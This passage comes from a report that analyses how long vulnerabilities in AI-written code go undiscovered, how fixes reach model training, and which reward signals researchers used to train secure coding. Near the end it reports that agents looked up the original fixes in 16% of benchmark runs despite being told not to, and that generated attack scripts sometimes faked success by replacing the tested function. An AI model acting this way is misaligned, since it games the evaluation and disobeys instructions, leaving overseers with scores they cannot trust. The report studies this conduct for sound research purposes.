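In the first year, the tool finds about 250 of the old hard flaws, and these dominate the average. New flaws already surface much sooner than before, but there are still too few of them to affect the average much. After several years, the backlog is nearly gone and the average approaches one year.

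This is the rise and fall that Alexopoulos and colleagues expected from fuzzing.

The average could also rise with a less useful tool. Suppose the tool finds only the hard flaws and people find the easy ones no faster than before. The average age in the first year would then be 7.9 years instead of 7.0. Someone who saw only the ages of the fixed flaws could hardly tell the two cases apart, although most new flaws surface twice as fast in one and no faster in the other. For the same reason, the greater number of old flaws in 2026 is weak evidence of how soon people will find the flaws that agents are writing now.

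### From report to repair

So far, developers haven't become noticeably faster at fixing reported flaws. The Zero Day Initiative passes researchers' findings to software companies and gives them 120 days to respond. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its cases and found that the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. It reached 148 days in the latest quarter, but that figure is based on only 28 fixed cases.

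The result shows that the large number of other reports had not clearly slowed the handling of those in the sample. It can't show how companies treat flaws found by AI, because no report in the sample lists an AI system as the finder. Chrome's bug tracker gives some idea of that. In 2026, the median time to fix a flaw reported by outsiders was 36 to 45 days, but 16 to 26 days if the report listed an AI finder.

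A repair time of about 100 days is less than 7% of the average lifetime in the eleven C and C++ projects. But if AI also reduced the time to discovery to 100 days, repair would take up half the lifetime.

These medians also cover only reports that led to a fix, and many reports do not. Lbath and colleagues compared several programmes by how they deliver their findings:

| Programme | Reports | Fixed |
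|---|---|---|
| **Part of the project's own testing** | | |
| OSS-Fuzz (Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects) | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| **Selected reports to outside developers** | | |
| Project Zero (Google's team of human researchers), 2019–2021 | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep (Google's AI agent) | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain (AI system) | 62 | 58% |
| **Reports sent in bulk to outside developers** | | |
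| syzbot (automatic reports from syzkaller), 2019–2023 | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Patch the Planet (programme run by a security firm) | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW (AI agent), on a bug bounty site | 1,060 | 12% |

Developers fixed 58% to 94% of the selected reports but only 5% to 26% of those sent in bulk. AI can't be the whole reason for the low rates, because syzbot's reports were also fixed at low rates before language models began to find flaws.

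Lbath and colleagues don't attribute the gap to the delivery route alone, because the programmes differ in many other ways. Developers had much longer to deal with Project Zero's reports than with Anthropic's, most of which are less than six months old. The reports that Anthropic sent directly may also include false alarms. However, the table's figures for OSS-Fuzz suggest that the route matters. OSS-Fuzz sent more reports than any other programme, yet developers fixed 71% of them within 90 days, perhaps because the projects had chosen to make the service part of their work. Three companies that searched their own code with AI also published many times as many fixes as before.

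### A growing pile of known flaws

Anthropic publishes running totals for its own programme. In May 2026, Coopersmith (2026) quoted an early version on a security mailing list, and the latest figures come from Anthropic (2026):

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of unpatched flaws tripled in less than six months. Over that time, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and developers patched about three. If reporting stopped today and developers kept patching at that rate, they would need almost four years to patch the rest.

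The age of the reports can explain only part of this. Even if all 629 patched flaws were among the 1,596 that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, about 60% of those 1,596 would still have been unpatched more than five months later.

The totals are rough. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, found that an earlier version of the page gave a total of 421 patched flaws, while the detailed list contained only 202. VulnCheck also warned that while a flaw waits in Anthropic's queue, developers may fix it on their own or after someone else reports it. Some reported flaws are real but in code that attackers can't normally reach, and developers may leave them unfixed.

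A larger backlog has formed before the reporting stage. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and judged 94% of those to be real. The firms check the most serious candidates first, so the share may be lower among the rest. Anthropic had already written in May that finding flaws had become much easier and that the bottleneck was people's capacity to check and report them and to create and install patches.

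If an auditing programme reports flaws faster than developers can fix them, it will shorten the time flaws stay undiscovered more than the total time they stay in the code.

### Agents that write the fixes

AI can also help with repairs. By October 2025, Google's agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, according to Lbath and colleagues. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) looked for signs of such work in 35,774 security advisories that GitHub had reviewed. In a review, GitHub's staff check the advisory and record which packages it affects. GitHub can then automatically warn projects that use those packages.

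In 469 cases, a commit cited by the advisory carried a trace of an AI agent, usually a line in the commit message. This count excludes another 29 cases that matched because two human contributors were called Devin, which is also the name of an AI agent. The share of advisories with such a trace rose from 1.0% in 2025 to 4.1% in 2026, and was between 6.4% and 9.9% from July to September. The true shares are probably higher. About half of the flaws were of high or critical severity, roughly the same share as in other advisories.

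The study also measured how long GitHub took to review an advisory after its publication elsewhere. Reviews took 22.0 days on average for cases with an AI trace and 19.5 days for others from the same months, a difference that could be due to chance. This doesn't support the idea that an agent's involvement speeds up the review. It also doesn't show whether agents write fixes faster, because the count starts when the advisory is public, and by then the fix often exists.

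The biggest change was a longer wait for everybody. For advisories that came from the project's own page on GitHub, the median wait rose from 0.4 days for those that entered GitHub's database in January 2026 to 41.4 days for those that entered in September. GitHub reviewed 1,560 advisories in May, more than five times its usual monthly number, and still fell behind. Attackers can therefore read about a flaw on the project's page before many users receive an automatic warning.

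### Whether the surge will end

Some developers expect the surge in bug reports to end once AI has searched the existing code. In March 2026, a commenter on LWN suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than developers were writing them and might be clearing a long backlog. rgmoore (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*, found this plausible but added that projects must check new code just as thoroughly before accepting it, or the backlog would form again.

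The program curl, which transfers data over networks, at first seemed to confirm this. In October 2025, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, finished going through 809 possible problems that two AI tools had reported. About 15% of them, roughly 120, were real, and the project fixed them. After one of the tools scanned the code again, Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Daniel's week* that the easy fixes were mostly done and that he saw a "diminishing return".

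Duplicate reports also suggest that the supply of bugs to find is limited. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, according to Lbath and colleagues. In a message reproduced in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, the creator of Linux complains that people who send AI-found bugs to a private list duplicate each other's work because they can't see each other's reports.

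However, the duplicates may only mean that many people use the same few models, which can find a limited number of flaws. A better model could find others.

That seems to have happened with curl. A year after the returns diminished, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the next release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious enough to bring the release forward by several weeks. This count isn't comparable with the earlier 120 problems, which included ordinary bugs, but curl clearly still had vulnerabilities for others to find after two AI tools had checked it.

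Linux shows no sign of running out of bugs either. The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote that work wasn't slowing down even in old parts of the kernel that should be stable. He had 1,732 unhandled messages about USB code from a few weeks. Not all of them will concern flaws, but people kept finding old errors in the USB code even after several rounds of fuzzing.

Across all software, Lbath and colleagues found no sign that flaws are running out in the code they could date. Far more people are now searching, however, which weakens this evidence. The number of credited finders rose 2.6-fold from 2025 to 2026, while the number of records with a credit rose 2.1-fold, so the average finder had about a fifth fewer credited records. This could be an early sign that flaws are getting scarcer, or it could reflect the many beginners among the finders.

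In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, doubts that repairing flaws one at a time can ever be enough. Gaynor describes an old web application in which every database command was open to SQL injection. The team wrote one safe function for database access, moved every command to it without inspecting each one, and added an automatic check that rejected any other method. This removed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two and kept developers from accidentally adding new ones. Gaynor estimates that six of the ten most common causes of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 can be remedied in a similar way.

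Such a change would be especially useful in a project that relies on agents, because it also removes flawed examples they might copy. It helps less with one-off mistakes like the netfilter leak. Provos agrees that faster patching can't keep up. He would rather limit what attackers can do after they exploit a flaw, for instance by blocking unexpected outgoing connections.

The OpenBSD data and curl's experience in 2025 suggest that a single tool will probably run out of flaws to find in code that nobody changes. But the tools improve every few months, and developers keep adding code. Lbath and colleagues sketch a scenario in which the surge peaks when some practitioners expect it to, then halves every 10 to 24 months. They based that decline partly on what happened after earlier audits and the arrival of fuzzing, so it is a guess about how AI will compare with those methods. The records show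 no sign of a peak yet.

### How soon people find flaws from 2025 and 2026

Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, proposes a test of whether the tools can find nearly every flaw. If they can, projects should soon be fixing only flaws introduced very recently. At the moment, the flaws being fixed are getting older. As the invented project shows, this could be a temporary effect of the backlog, so the test will become informative only after the backlog has shrunk.

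A better measure would be how many of the flaws introduced in a given year are found within a fixed time. The available data don't allow this yet. Lbath and colleagues report the age of flaws when developers fixed them, but don't separate recent flaws by year of introduction. Qu's Linux data do separate them, but end in January 2026, before most of the surge. The flaws traced to AI tools don't help either, because right-censoring makes them look young.

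Even a good count for the first year would be hard to interpret. Suppose that developers used to introduce 100 flaws a year in some group of projects, and that people found them after four years on average. The table compares this with two possible changes:

| | Flaws introduced | Average time to discovery | Found in the first year | Found in the third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 4 years | 22 | 13 |
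| More flaws | 286 | 4 years | 63 | 38 |
| Faster discovery | 100 | 1 year | 63 | 9 |

In the first year after code is written, nobody could tell whether agents had made it nearly three times as bad or AI auditors were finding vulnerabilities four times as fast. The difference becomes obvious in the third year, which is 2028 for code written in early 2026.

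## Whether discoveries arrive in time for a model's training

By 2028, when it should be clearer how many flaws the code of early 2026 contained, few people will still use the models that wrote it. This suggests an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Coding agents write vulnerabilities that pass the tests, reviews and scans of the day.
2. People find most of these vulnerabilities long afterwards.
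3. By then, the developer has replaced the model that wrote them.
4. Therefore, the discoveries don't correct the training of coding models.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. More than half of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's working programs in AutoBaxBench were vulnerable, and flaws traced to AI tools have reached users in published software. The second premise fits human-written code well, but AI auditing may be making it less true. The release dates of current models support the third premise.

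The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true, because a flaw discovered too late to help train the model that wrote it may still help train a later one. Later models can also learn from flaws that people or other models wrote.

### From a discovery to a released model

Before a discovery can change a model, somebody must report the flaw, a developer must fix it, and the project must publish the fix as a commit. An AI company must then collect that commit along with other public code, train a model on it and release the model.

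The last steps currently take a few months. The table shows how long before each release the main body of training data ended, counted from the end of the month given. (Fable is Anthropic's line of models for the most demanding work, above Opus.)

| Model | Released in 2026 | Training data up to | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | August 2025 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | January 2026 | 2.5 |
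| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | January 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | January 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | June 2026 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | April 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | June 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | June 2026 | 4 |

The cut-offs come from Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* for the older Claude models, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* and *Models overview* for the newer ones, and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

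A new model doesn't always have newer training data. Three of the Claude models in the table share the January cut-off, and three share the June one. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, that model's knowledge reaches March 2026 in some domains but stops at January 2025 in others, as it does for the rest of the Gemini 3 family.

Some training data is collected within about a month of a model's release. OpenAI states in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it crawled the web until about May and collected some data as late as 6 August, four weeks before the model reached the EU market. Anthropic reports in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, that it collected some data in July 2026, the month of that model's release. Neither company specifies what the latest material was.

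Even a flaw that people find quickly can be discovered too late for the training of several models. Suppose an agent running Opus 4.6 introduced a flaw on the day of that model's release, and a researcher reported it 90 days later, on 6 May. If the repair took 100 days, roughly the usual time in the Zero Day Initiative's cases, the fix would have appeared on 14 August. It would probably be missing from the training data of Fable 5.2, which was released in November but had a June cut-off.

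Many fixes never become public, because companies keep most of their code private. AI companies can learn about some of this code from their users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on data from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' privacy settings. Anthropic may use data from its own staff's use of internal models, as well as coding sessions if the user reports a bug or gives permission. But a session usually ends when the feature seems to work. Someone who finds a vulnerability in that feature four years later will probably report it to the software's owner, not to the company that trained the agent.

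Collecting a fix also doesn't guarantee that a model learns from it. The public data may contain many old copies of the flawed file and only a few of the corrected one. Anthropic (2026) removes duplicates from its training data, and because a one-line fix barely changes a file, deduplication could discard either version. Not every model is trained on exercises based on known flaws, either. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks", although this seems to refer to finding and exploiting flaws and may not rule out training in secure programming.

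### How often new models appear

Anthropic released five Opus models between February and September 2026, at intervals of 42 to 70 days. The exact dates are partly inferred from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, in which the company promises not to retire each model before a certain date. That date appears to be one year after the model's release. For Fable 5, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives both dates, which are exactly one year apart.

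OpenAI also released a new model about every two months on average. Its *Changelog* dates GPT-5.4 to 5 March, GPT-5.5 to 24 April and GPT-5.6 to 9 July. GPT-6 Astra followed 56 days later.

In the invented web service, the developers add the missing length check in September 2030. If the gap between a model's training data and its release stays as it is now, the first models to learn from that fix would appear around the start of 2031. By then, Anthropic would have released about thirty more Opus models if it kept its 2026 pace.

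People continue to use an older model for some time after its successor is released. The Claude 4 models that Anthropic has retired were available for about 12 to 14 months. Some products drop models sooner. GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot would stop offering Opus 4.6 on 1 September 2026, less than seven months after the model's release, although Anthropic still offers it.

A model that remains available may not change either. OpenAI lets customers lock in a particular version so that its behaviour stays the same. In that case, even a discovery made the day after release could only improve a later version.

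### The share found during six months of use

How many flaws would people find before most users have moved on? Suppose that a model writes code at an even pace for six months and that people find its flaws at a constant rate. Code from the first day has had six months of exposure by the end, and code from the last day has had none. If T is the length of the deployment and m is the mean lifetime, averaging the exponential formula over the whole period gives:

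```
share found by the end = 1 − (m/T) × (1 − exp(−T/m))
```

With T = 182.5 days and the mean m = 1,501 days from the eleven C and C++ projects, T/m is about 0.122 and the share is 5.8%. Dividing the code's average exposure of three months by the mean gives nearly the same answer (91/1,501, or 6.1%). If people used the model evenly for a year, the share would rise to 11%.

As before, these shares leave out flaws that nobody ever finds.

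A successor's training data also end before its release. Suppose a new model is released just as the six months end, and its training data end four months earlier. By that cut-off, the older model has written only two months of code, and developers have fixed 0.7% of the flaws from the whole deployment.

After the deployment, people keep finding flaws in the code it produced. The next table shows the share that they have found and fixed at different times after the model's release, for three mean lifetimes:

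| Time since release | Mean of 1,501 days | Mean of 365 days | Mean of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.8% | 21% | 54% |
| 1 year | 17% | 52% | 93% |
| 2 years | 35% | 82% | over 99% |
| 4 years | 60% | 98% | over 99% |

If flaws go undiscovered for as long as they have in the past, a model whose training data end two years after the older model's release could learn from about a third of the older model's flaws. At its current pace, the company would have released about a dozen models in those two years. If the mean lifetime of a flaw fell to one year, the new model could learn from four fifths of the flaws.

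If flaws lasted 100 days on average, the second premise would be false, because people would find and fix most of them while the model was still in wide use. But repair alone can take 100 days, so faster discovery wouldn't be enough.

### How many examples training needs

Training doesn't need every flaw, so even 5.8% may be plenty. If a model makes ten million commits in six months, and one in 1,000 contains a vulnerability that people will eventually find, there would be 10,000 such vulnerabilities. People would find and fix about 580 of them by the end of the deployment. Ten million commits is plausible, since Zhao counted more than 15 million by Claude Code on GitHub by March 2026. A data cut-off four months before the deployment ends would still leave 67 examples.

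The first examples of a common mistake also arrive much sooner than the mean lifetime suggests. If n similar flaws are hidden and each has a chance of 1/m of being found on a given day, the chance that somebody finds at least one of them is about n/m. The average wait for the first discovery is therefore m/n:

| Similar flaws written on the same day | Average wait for the first discovery |
|---|---|
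| 1 | 1,501 days |
| 5 | 300 days |
| 100 | 15 days |

With 100 flaws, people find the tenth after about five months on average, although a typical flaw in the group takes years to find. Long lifetimes therefore matter most for rare mistakes. This calculation assumes that people find each flaw independently of the others. If they miss all 100 for the same reason, for instance because no tool checks for that mistake, the first discovery could take much longer.

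Trainers don't need flaws written by their own model. Most CVE records from 2026 presumably concern human-written code, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that agents make many of the same mistakes as people. A repaired human mistake can therefore help train a coding model, even if the same mistake appeared only recently in the agent's code.

This is the best reply to the original argument, but it doesn't fully explain familiar mistakes. If examples were all that models needed, they should rarely write log injection vulnerabilities, a standard CWE class with a well-known remedy. Yet models still fail most of Veracode's log injection tasks, though the scanner's strictness may explain part of this. Sun and colleagues' agents also recognised most of their own flaws when asked to review their code. Late discovery can't be the main obstacle for mistakes like these, because the remedies were available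 long ago and models still don't reliably apply them.

### Whether the first discoveries are the easy ones

A few hundred early examples are less useful if they are all of one kind. Suppose that 70% of a model's flaws are easy and last six months on average, while 30% are hard and last eight years. For 1,000 flaws written on the same day, the exponential formula gives:

| Time since writing | Easy flaws found | Hard flaws found | Hard share of those found | Hard share of those left |
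|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 442 | 18 | 4% | 52% |
| 2 years | 687 | 66 | 9% | 95% |
| 5 years | 700 | 139 | 17% | almost 100% |

After six months, hard flaws make up only 4% of the examples available for training but already about half of the flaws still in the code. A developer who trained the next model on the known flaws and tested it on more of the same kind might see a large improvement and conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

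One way to check whether real flaws form such a mixture is to compare the median and mean in the lifetime data. In an exponential distribution, the median is 0.69 times the mean (the natural logarithm of 2), and no mixture of exponential distributions can have a higher ratio. Mixing easy and hard flaws lowers the ratio because the many short lifetimes pull the median down while a few very long ones keep the mean high. In the invented mixture, the mean is 2.75 years and the median is seven months, a ratio of 0.21.

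For the vulnerabilities that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied, the ratio is 0.72. It is above 0.69 in each of the eleven projects, ranging from 0.77 for Chromium to 1.02 for tcpdump. The combined ratio is lower because pooling projects with different means creates a mixture. The researchers conclude that, at least after release, different categories of vulnerability seem equally hard to find and people discover them in random order. If so, the early discoveries are a fair sample of those to come, and a model could learn from a few hundred of them much of what it could learn from the rest.

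However, CVE records leave out most flaws caught within days and all those still hidden, so the code could contain a mixture that this data doesn't show.

Linux bugs of every kind look very different. Qu first collected 9,876 bugs that developers had fixed in 2025. Counting only fixes from a recent year avoids the problem that older fixes often lacked a "Fixes:" tag. These bugs lasted 2.8 years on average, but the median was only 1.0 year, a ratio of 0.36. A simple mixture reproduces the main figures much better than a single exponential distribution does. In this mixture, 43% of bugs last about four months on average and 57% last about 4.6 years:

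| | Bugs fixed in 2025 | Single exponential | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lifetime | 2.8 years | 2.8 years | 2.8 years |
| Median lifetime | 1.0 year | 1.9 years | 0.9 years |
| Lasted over 5 years | 19.4% | 17% | 19% |
| Lasted over 10 years | 6.6% | 3% | 6% |

The values in the mixture were free to vary, so the good fit is only weak evidence for exactly two groups. Still, the average for the long-lived group is close to the 4.7 years that Alexopoulos and colleagues found for Linux vulnerabilities. The short-lived group may be bugs that developers catch before anyone requests a CVE record, or bugs that mostly aren't vulnerabilities.

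Differences between types of bug don't explain the whole spread in lifetimes. In Qu's data for all years, buffer overflows lasted 3.1 years on average with a median of 1.5, so the ratio of median to mean was 0.48. That ratio was between 0.32 and 0.56 for every type Qu lists, although missing tags on older fixes distort these figures.

If flaws in AI-written code followed the mixture for Linux bugs, hard flaws would make up about 15% of the discoveries in the first six months and 83% of the flaws still undiscovered. That difference is smaller than in the invented case, but the early discoveries would still be a poor sample.

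Old human-written code can supply some of the missing examples. AI auditing is now uncovering many severe flaws that survived for ten years or more, so trainers have more examples of hard-to-find flaws than before. These help if agents make the same subtle mistakes as people. If agents also make subtle mistakes that people rarely make, the old code will contain few examples of them, and trainers will have to wait until someone finds them in the agents' own code.

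### When a late lesson still helps

Even a very late discovery is useful if new models still make the same mistake. Suppose that a company releases a model every two months and that a certain habit causes 100 flaws per model. The habit is subtle enough that trainers learn about it only after a delay, and they then remove it completely. The table shows how many flaws the habit causes in total:

| | Lesson after 10 months | Lesson after 4 years | No lesson |
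|---|---|---|---|
| Habit would last 10 years | 500 | 2,400 | 6,000 |
| Habit would last 1 year | 500 | 600 | 600 |

If the habit would otherwise last ten years, a lesson that arrives after four years still prevents 3,600 flaws. The delay does harm, but only once. If other changes in training would remove the habit after a year anyway, the same lesson prevents nothing. A company whose models kept acquiring new short-lived habits could learn about every one of them too late to benefit.

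Some habits persist from one model to the next. The pass rate for log injection has hardly changed since Veracode's first report in 2025, although developers have released many new models since then. This may be because successive models are trained on much of the same public code, or because some are trained on the output of earlier models. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate some of the training data for GPT-6 Astra. If that data included code, it could have passed on the older models' mistakes unless OpenAI filtered them out.

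Veracode's tests cover only four well-known classes of weakness, so they can't show whether subtler habits also last for years. A trainer would depend most on late discoveries for those habits.

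## Training signals that do not wait for discovery

For many other mistakes, a trainer doesn't have to wait for someone to discover the flaw, because a computer can score code for security minutes after a model writes it. For the display-name feature, a grader could inspect the copying line, send a 68-byte name to the running program, or ask another model to review the code. A trainer could also turn an old flaw from a different program into an exercise. Researchers tried all four approaches in 2025 and 2026, mostly on fairly small open models.

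### Static analysis as a reward

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) describes REAL, a system that combines static analysis and functional checks in one reward. If the analyser finds nothing wrong and the code works, training makes similar code more likely. The analyser works without a prepared attack, so a trainer can use it on new tasks straight away.

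The signal is noisy, however. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested the analyser CodeQL on code written for CWEval, a benchmark of 119 security-critical tasks. CodeQL flagged 34% of the vulnerable cases and 18% of the safe ones, so a reward based on it would miss about two thirds of the vulnerable code.

A clean scan also doesn't show that the code works. In a small pilot described in *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali (2026) rewarded a model for both function and security. The analyser Bandit found no problems in any of the resulting programs, but only 60% were valid code and only 5% passed at least one functional test.

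### Attacks on the running program

A successful attack is clearer evidence of a vulnerability than a scanner's warning. In *SecureVibe*, a project of Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) used functional and security tests to train the open model Qwen 3.5 35B. An attempt received a reward of 1 if it passed both kinds of test, 0.5 if it passed only the functional tests, −0.5 if it failed both, and less than −0.5 if it produced no usable change.

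The model attempts each task eight times. Training then compares each reward with the others in the group:

```
advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
```

A positive advantage makes similar code more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Three invented groups show what this means for vulnerable code:

| Eight attempts | Advantage if broken | If working but vulnerable | If working and secure |
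|---|---|---|---|
| 2 broken, 5 vulnerable, 1 secure | −1.64 | +0.38 | +1.39 |
| 7 vulnerable, 1 secure | – | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 8 vulnerable | – | 0 | – |

In the first group, training encourages the vulnerable programs because they score better than the broken ones. In the last group, the attack exposes the flaw every time, but all the attempts score the same, so the model learns nothing. The model has to write a secure version at least once before training can favour that version. About 30% of attempts earned the full reward on web applications from AutoBaxBench, compared with 15% on features for existing projects.

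The researchers therefore also tried a method that doesn't depend on success. A copy of the model receives a hint about the specific danger, and training moves the model without the hint towards the copy's choices. Before either method, they fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on selected examples. These included successful work by stronger models and exercises in planning and testing for security. The table shows the results on tasks that they had kept out of training:

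| | Web applications: work | Work and are secure | Existing projects: work | Work and are secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.7% | 18.5% | 58.3% | 13.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 47.7% | 32.2% | 62.0% | 12.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 51.0% | 33.9% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then hints | 46.8% | 32.9% | 60.0% | 15.3% |

Fine-tuning produced most of the security gain on web applications. Reinforcement learning added 1.7 points, which is within the variation between repeated runs. On existing projects, no method gained more than two points. The training did not reduce general programming ability, since all three trained versions beat the original model on SWE-bench Verified.

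Exploits written in advance work only for the tasks they were written for. Le and colleagues' system, FALCON, uses a model to write new attacks for each program. It then applies fixed rules to a record of what the program did, such as the commands it executed. FALCON also has to check the attacks, because an attack script can produce a false success, for example by replacing the function it is supposed to test. In one set of experiments, FALCON rejected 11% of the scripts for such reasons.

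The rules judged about 98% of cases correctly when Le and colleagues supplied the benchmark's own inputs, but that accuracy doesn't help if no attack triggers the flaw. During training, FALCON gives a program the full security reward if no rule reports a violation, even if none of the attacks was valid.

### Review by another model

An AI reviewer can judge code that won't run on its own, such as a single function. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) preferred a reviewer to static analysis because the most thorough analysers are slow, often need code that compiles, and cover only a fixed set of CWE classes. They trained a small model as the reviewer on code with known vulnerabilities and used its verdicts as a reward.

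On four test sets, the reviewer caught 81% of the vulnerable code on average, but only 59% of its warnings were correct. If half of the code in these sets was vulnerable, the reviewer also flagged more than half of the safe code. Larger models have similar trouble. In a source code review test by Le and colleagues, GPT-5.2 flagged 72% of the vulnerable cases and 50% of the safe ones.

Wu and colleagues also give the reviewer the CWE class of flaw that each task is likely to produce. This makes its verdicts more accurate, but a program with a flaw of another class can still pass. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) uses a model's judgements to reward individual fragments of code, and reports that the training is similarly limited by the judging model's knowledge of security.

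An empty program would always pass a security review, so Wu and colleagues penalise code that is much shorter or longer than the original model's answer and favour code with a similar structure. This suits flaws that can be fixed by adding a check, but it could discourage a model from replacing an unsafe design with a safer one.

Their training improved security in three open models at little cost to function:

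| Model | Safe programs | Functional score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 44.0% → 49.0% | 39.4% → 41.8% | 20.0% → 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 47.6% → 55.4% | 52.4% → 51.0% | 28.4% → 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.6% → 54.0% | 57.3% → 56.3% | 32.5% → 35.8% |

The combined score, which counts each safe program in proportion to how well it works, rose by two to three and a half points. When the researchers left the reviewer's verdict out of the last model's reward, about three quarters of that model's gain disappeared, so the gain depended mainly on the reviewer.

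### Old fixes as new exercises

A vulnerability fixed years ago can help train a new model. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made 679 exercises from security fixes in 344 projects. For each one, they took the code from before the fix, removed the affected feature and wrote a request to implement that feature without mentioning the danger. An AI agent then wrote security tests. The researchers kept a set of tests only if at least one test failed on the flawed code and passed on the repaired code.

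The new tests check whether an attack has its intended effect. Developers' own tests often demand a detail of the original repair, so they can reject a program that is safe for a different reason. On 2,450 working solutions by AI agents, the results were as follows:

| | Vulnerable solutions rejected | Secure solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' tests | 98.3% | 16.7% |
| New tests | 98.6% | 2.8% |

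The percentages in the first column are probably too high. The two sets of tests agreed on 93% of the solutions, and the researchers treated those results as correct, so a solution counted as secure if both sets missed a flaw in it.

The researchers then used the tests to select successful work by a larger model and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on it. They measured the effect on SusVibes, a set of 186 feature requests like those that Zhao, Wang and colleagues had used to test agents:

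| Model | Working features | Working and secure | Secure share of working features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 24 | 4 | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after training | 52 | 11 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 157 | 40 | 25% |

The trained model wrote nearly three times as many secure features, mainly because it wrote more features that worked. GPT-5.6 Sol is far better at making features work, but its working features were only slightly more likely to be secure. The shares of secure features are low because these requests are riskier than ordinary work.

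Old fixes are also public, so an agent may look them up. In 5,174 runs on SusVibes with the project's history and a network connection available, agents found and used the original code in 16% of cases, although they had been told not to. Training on such runs would reward agents for searching instead of programming securely, so the researchers deleted the history and blocked internet access for their own exercises.

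Old fixes can also supply examples for preference learning, which trains a model to favour the better of two versions. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,353 repaired C and C++ functions. An AI model marked the points where a programmer could easily make a dangerous choice, such as using an unsafe function to copy text. The model being trained then continued the code from each point and was trained to favour the repaired version over its own continuation. As the model improves, its continuations contain fewer mistakes, so the comparison becomes less informative.

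In a Python experiment with the same method, the share of CodeLlama-7B's programs that passed a CodeQL scan rose from 55.0% to 75.8%, while the model's score on ordinary programming exercises hardly changed. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) also compares secure and insecure versions of code, and concentrates the training on the parts that affect security.

### Flaw classes absent from training

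All four signals rely on flaws that people already understand. They would be much more useful if training on some CWE classes also prevented flaws in others. Wang, Peng and colleagues tested this on 78 SusVibes tasks and 140 BaxBench tasks with classes that were absent from their training data. (Seven of the SusVibes tasks also had a class that was present.) The table gives the number of tasks:

| | SusVibes: work | Work and are secure | BaxBench: work | Work and are secure |
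|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16 | 6 | 44 | 15 |
| Fine-tuning | 24 | 10 | 47 | 19 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 26 | 12 | 55 | 25 |
| Fine-tuning, then hints | 30 | 15 | 56 | 19 |

The number of secure programs rose in every case, but so did the number of working ones. On SusVibes, the version trained with hints produced 15 secure programs. It would have produced about 11 if the share of working programs that were secure had stayed the same, so roughly half of its gain came from better security. On BaxBench, its whole gain came from writing more working programs. Reinforcement learning did better there, producing 25 secure programs, compared with about 19 if the share had stayed the same.

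The BaxBench vulnerability classes absent from the training data were log injection, resource exhaustion and unsafe file uploads. The researchers point out that unsafe uploads resemble path traversal, which was in the training data, so the absent classes were not entirely new problems.

Chen and colleagues tested three models on 40 absent classes and counted the flaws in their code:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Preference learning |
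|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 64 | 50 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30 | 58 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 37 | 56 | 32 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on secure code made two of the three models worse. Preference learning helped CodeLlama-7B a lot, but its improvements to the other two models were small enough to be due to chance.

In the most demanding test, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026, *SecPI*) trained the model QwQ 32B on injection flaws and tested it on memory flaws, a very different group, then did the reverse. Security improved in both directions, but the size of the improvement is unclear. The paper reports that after training on injection flaws, 73.3% of all programs in the memory tests were correct and secure, but only 51.3% of the correct programs were secure. The first figure can't be higher than the second, so the labels are probably wrong.

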